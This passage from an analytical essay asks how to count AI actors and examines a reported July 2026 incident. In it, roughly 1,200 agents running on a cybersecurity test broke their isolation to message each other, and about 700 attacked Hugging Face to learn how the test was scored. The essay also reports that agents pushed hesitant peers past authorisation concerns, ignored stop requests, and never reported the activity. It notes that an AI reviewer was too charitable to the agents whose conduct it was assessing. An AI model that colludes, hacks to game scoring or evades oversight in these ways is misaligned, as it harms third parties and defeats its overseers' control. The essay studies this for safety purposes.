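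Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, doubts that AI individuals have one natural boundary. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. One tree can be felled without killing the rest, but the whole grove can also be seen as one organism. An AI individual could likewise be a single conversation, a model, a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates, or the character itself. One set of weights can play several characters, and Kulveit thinks that fine-tuning could reproduce a character fairly well on another model's weights. If so, an individual defined by its character could span two lineages.

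The number of independent actors matters for safety plans that set AIs against each other, because the outcome of a game depends on who the players are. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making them fence. It is hard to have a real fight, because you know what both hands will do. The comparison doesn't quite fit AI models, since two copies in separate conversations can't read each other's text. Kulveit's better argument is that they don't need to, because a copy that expects others like it to act in a certain way can treat its own choice as evidence of theirs.

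A small game shows how much this could matter. Two copies watch each other for misconduct. If both keep quiet, each gets 3 points, and if both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A copy that takes the other's choice as fixed will always report, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Now suppose that a copy thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability $p$. Keeping quiet then looks better if

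$$3p > p + 5(1-p), \quad\text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71.$$

So similar copies could protect each other without communicating, but only if they reason in this way, which similarity alone doesn't guarantee.

Training also affects whose success a model works towards. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* points out that developers could reward two copies of one model for a joint solution to a mathematics problem. They could also let Claude and GPT take turns and train the pair as a single player. Models from different lineages would then learn to serve one goal. Two copies of one model that were rewarded separately might have less reason to cooperate.

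### 1,200 agents and one attack

An incident in July 2026 offers a partial test of these ideas. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a difficult cybersecurity test, using tens of thousands of agents, each a running copy of a model with its own task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

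About 95% of the attackers ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the internal model was the main driver of the attack. The two models are comparable in size, but that doesn't show whether they share starting weights.

Sol agents may have been less inclined to join the attack. They produced 122 (about 10%) of the 1,196 transcripts that METR received from a search for users of the message board, but made up only 5% of the attackers. If these figures are comparable, about 29% of the Sol agents on the board took part, compared with 62% of the others. The difference could also be because Sol agents' runs ended at different times from the others'.

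Timing also explains most of the gap between 1,200 and 700. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined it. At most about 50 of this group stayed out, compared with about 500 of the full 1,200. Most of those 500 had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived too late to do much, so their absence doesn't show that they dissented.

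Some agents dissented. One recognised the activity as malicious and avoided it altogether. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that proposed it complied. The agent that vetoed the plan had itself supplied the first working Hugging Face credentials.

Near-unanimity doesn't prove that the agents made a single decision. Many separate actors with the same problem might all choose the same solution. What matters is whether their choices *change* together. Let $q$ be the share of agents that join in a given situation, and $\bar q$ its average over all situations. If the agents otherwise choose independently, the correlation between two agents' choices is

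$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}.$$

If 90% joined in every situation, the variance would be zero and the agents would count as independent. In July the share rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one agent made a discovery that made it possible to get into Hugging Face. If we treat 20% and 90% as the shares in two equally likely situations, $\bar q = 0.55$, the variance is 0.1225 and the correlation is about 0.5. The effective number of independent actors among the 533 agents would then be about two. This is a rough illustration, because we can't tell from one incident how the agents would behave in others, and because they were reading each other's messages.

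### A superorganism or an alliance?

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might help the others learn how the scoring worked. One that still had a large budget left concluded, "Sacrifice rational." METR found hardly any explicit trades and noticed no agents using the others' work without contributing, so the agents cooperated more readily than self-interested strangers would.

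However, most of the volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget, or that believed an earlier mistake had ruined their score. The agent that invented one of the riskier experiments cancelled its own attempt because the danger to its task outweighed the likely benefit. Another agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours until a third pressed it to keep its word, whereas members of Shulman's superorganism would not have needed persuading.

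The reasons agents gave for joining the attack also look more like those of allies. METR used AI tools to label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, and only 21 mentioned helping or strengthening the group. METR didn't check the labels carefully, but they fit OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents had a common obstacle, and cooperation was a good way for each to get past it.

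The July agents also picked up new goals from one another, whereas in Shulman's scenario fresh copies keep a group faithful to its original values. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought an action was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The agents also came into conflict, and some ignored requests to stop interfering with others' work.

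The weights still explain part of the agents' unity. Two agents separately invented the same kind of mailbox for messages, about five hours apart, and agents often understood notes that seemed too brief to follow. METR suggests that they could do this because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Training may explain the rest. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messaging grew out of training that taught agents to work together. If so, the agents learned to cooperate, and identical weights alone do not produce cooperation.

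Models with different weights still cooperated. Sol and the internal model worked on the same attack. In a separate test, a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's later Astra, used material that earlier agents had left behind, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

No agent was in overall command. The most prominent organiser on the board sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. METR used its tools to identify eleven other agents as the main coordinators of the attack. All eleven had stopped by early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents ended at the same moment. METR suspects an outside process shut them down.

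There was therefore one actor under thin identification: OpenAI, which had started every agent and later locked away the internal model's weights. Moonshot could not have locked away K3's weights, since other companies have copies. The number of actors is unclear under thick identification, because no human directed the attack and the agents formed a loose hierarchy whose leaders changed within days.

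Arbel and colleagues propose that the law create clear units instead of searching for them. Each unit would be an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, and that can act only by presenting a secure digital certificate. The AIs in charge would need the company's money and computing power for their own goals, so they would share the certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, and companies whose AIs misjudged whom to share it with would go broke.

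The July agents did something a little like this. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had published keys by the end of 13 July. But METR found an agent that apparently acted on a signature without checking it. An A-corp would depend on its managers to check signatures more carefully.

### Relatives as guards

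The hope that AI systems will keep each other in check requires only that one of them raise the alarm. In July none did. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered telling a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none that tried. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of trying, the probability that none would try was $0.99^{1300}$, or about two in a million. Either the chance was much lower than 1%, or a shared cause kept them all silent.

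The agents probably stayed silent partly because they had no obvious way to report anything. Some noted that there was no user to tell, and others thought reporting wasn't their job. They might have reported if they had been given a channel and told to use it, so their silence doesn't prove that copies will always cover for each other. It does show that adding copies is no substitute for adding independent observers.

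METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, because the transcripts were too long for people to read. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive, and a second Sol reviewer said that the first might have overstated the concern. METR noticed no lies but could not rule them out. Any language model might be this charitable. Comparing Sol's reports with those of another developer's model on the same transcripts would help test whether shared lineage was the cause.

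Owners can openly set copies of a model against each other. Two law firms on opposite sides of a case could both use Tenet, and each copy would argue for its own client. The firms would be real opponents, but both might overlook the same weak point because the model they share tends to miss it.

Separate lineages can also act together by agreement. Shulman imagines two rival countries, each run by copies of a different emulation, that want to ban a dangerous technology but don't trust each other. They could form inspection teams with copies from both sides, and any member could alert the world to a violation. Regularly returning the inspectors to their saved states would stop them from carrying secrets home. The two lineages would behave as one actor on the treaty but could remain rivals on everything else.

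### Choosing a count

Mistakes about lineage can make power seem either more or less evenly balanced than it is. Suppose ten companies each fine-tune the same open model, and an eleventh trains its own from scratch. Someone who counts models will find ten potential checks on any one of them. But if the shared base has a flaw that survives fine-tuning, ten of the eleven may fail together. Anyone who wanted a higher count could inflate it further by adding quantized copies, at almost no cost.

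Counting base models gives two, even though the models have ten separate owners. It would also put Tenet on the Chinese side of a contest between countries, although Moonshot can't tell Harvey what to do with it. People have a reason to count fine-tunes if they think power over AI is safely spread out, or bases if they think it is dangerously concentrated. As with the eight models counted earlier, two methods can both give a count of five and still group the models differently.

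A better approach is to choose the count by the question:

| Question | What to count | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Will one flaw affect them all? | Groups of models that fail together | Tests for that flaw, descent of weights, links through training data |
| Who can bargain or fight? | Parties with their own aims and the means to pursue them | Who gives the instructions, whether the AIs follow them, agreements between parties |
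| How concentrated is control? | Parties that can change, stop or withdraw a model, weighted by how much it is used | Contracts, hosting, who holds the weights, shares of use |

When the concern is *shared flaws*, the number of companies or running copies hardly matters. Grouping models by descent is a sensible first guess, because fine-tunes may inherit a defect from their base model, but models from different developers also share many errors. Testing the models directly for shared flaws is better wherever such a test exists.

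*Bargaining and conflict* depend on aims, so the actors are usually people and companies. An AI system counts as a separate actor only when its behaviour departs from what its owner wants, as it did in July. The number of actors in a rebellious group of copies then depends on whether its members would split if someone offered some of them a better deal. Nobody seems to have made the July agents such an offer, though their haggling over sacrifices suggests that some might have accepted.

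The number of running copies is a useful measure of an actor's strength. A single actor with a thousand copies can do things it couldn't do with one, and METR thinks the agents together reached several goals that even one very long-running agent would probably have missed.

For *concentration of control*, shares of use matter as much as the number of parties. If one of the eleven companies above handled 90% of all the work, the group would amount to little more than one controller. A host such as Fireworks also counts as a controller, because it can cut off a company that only rents access to an open model.
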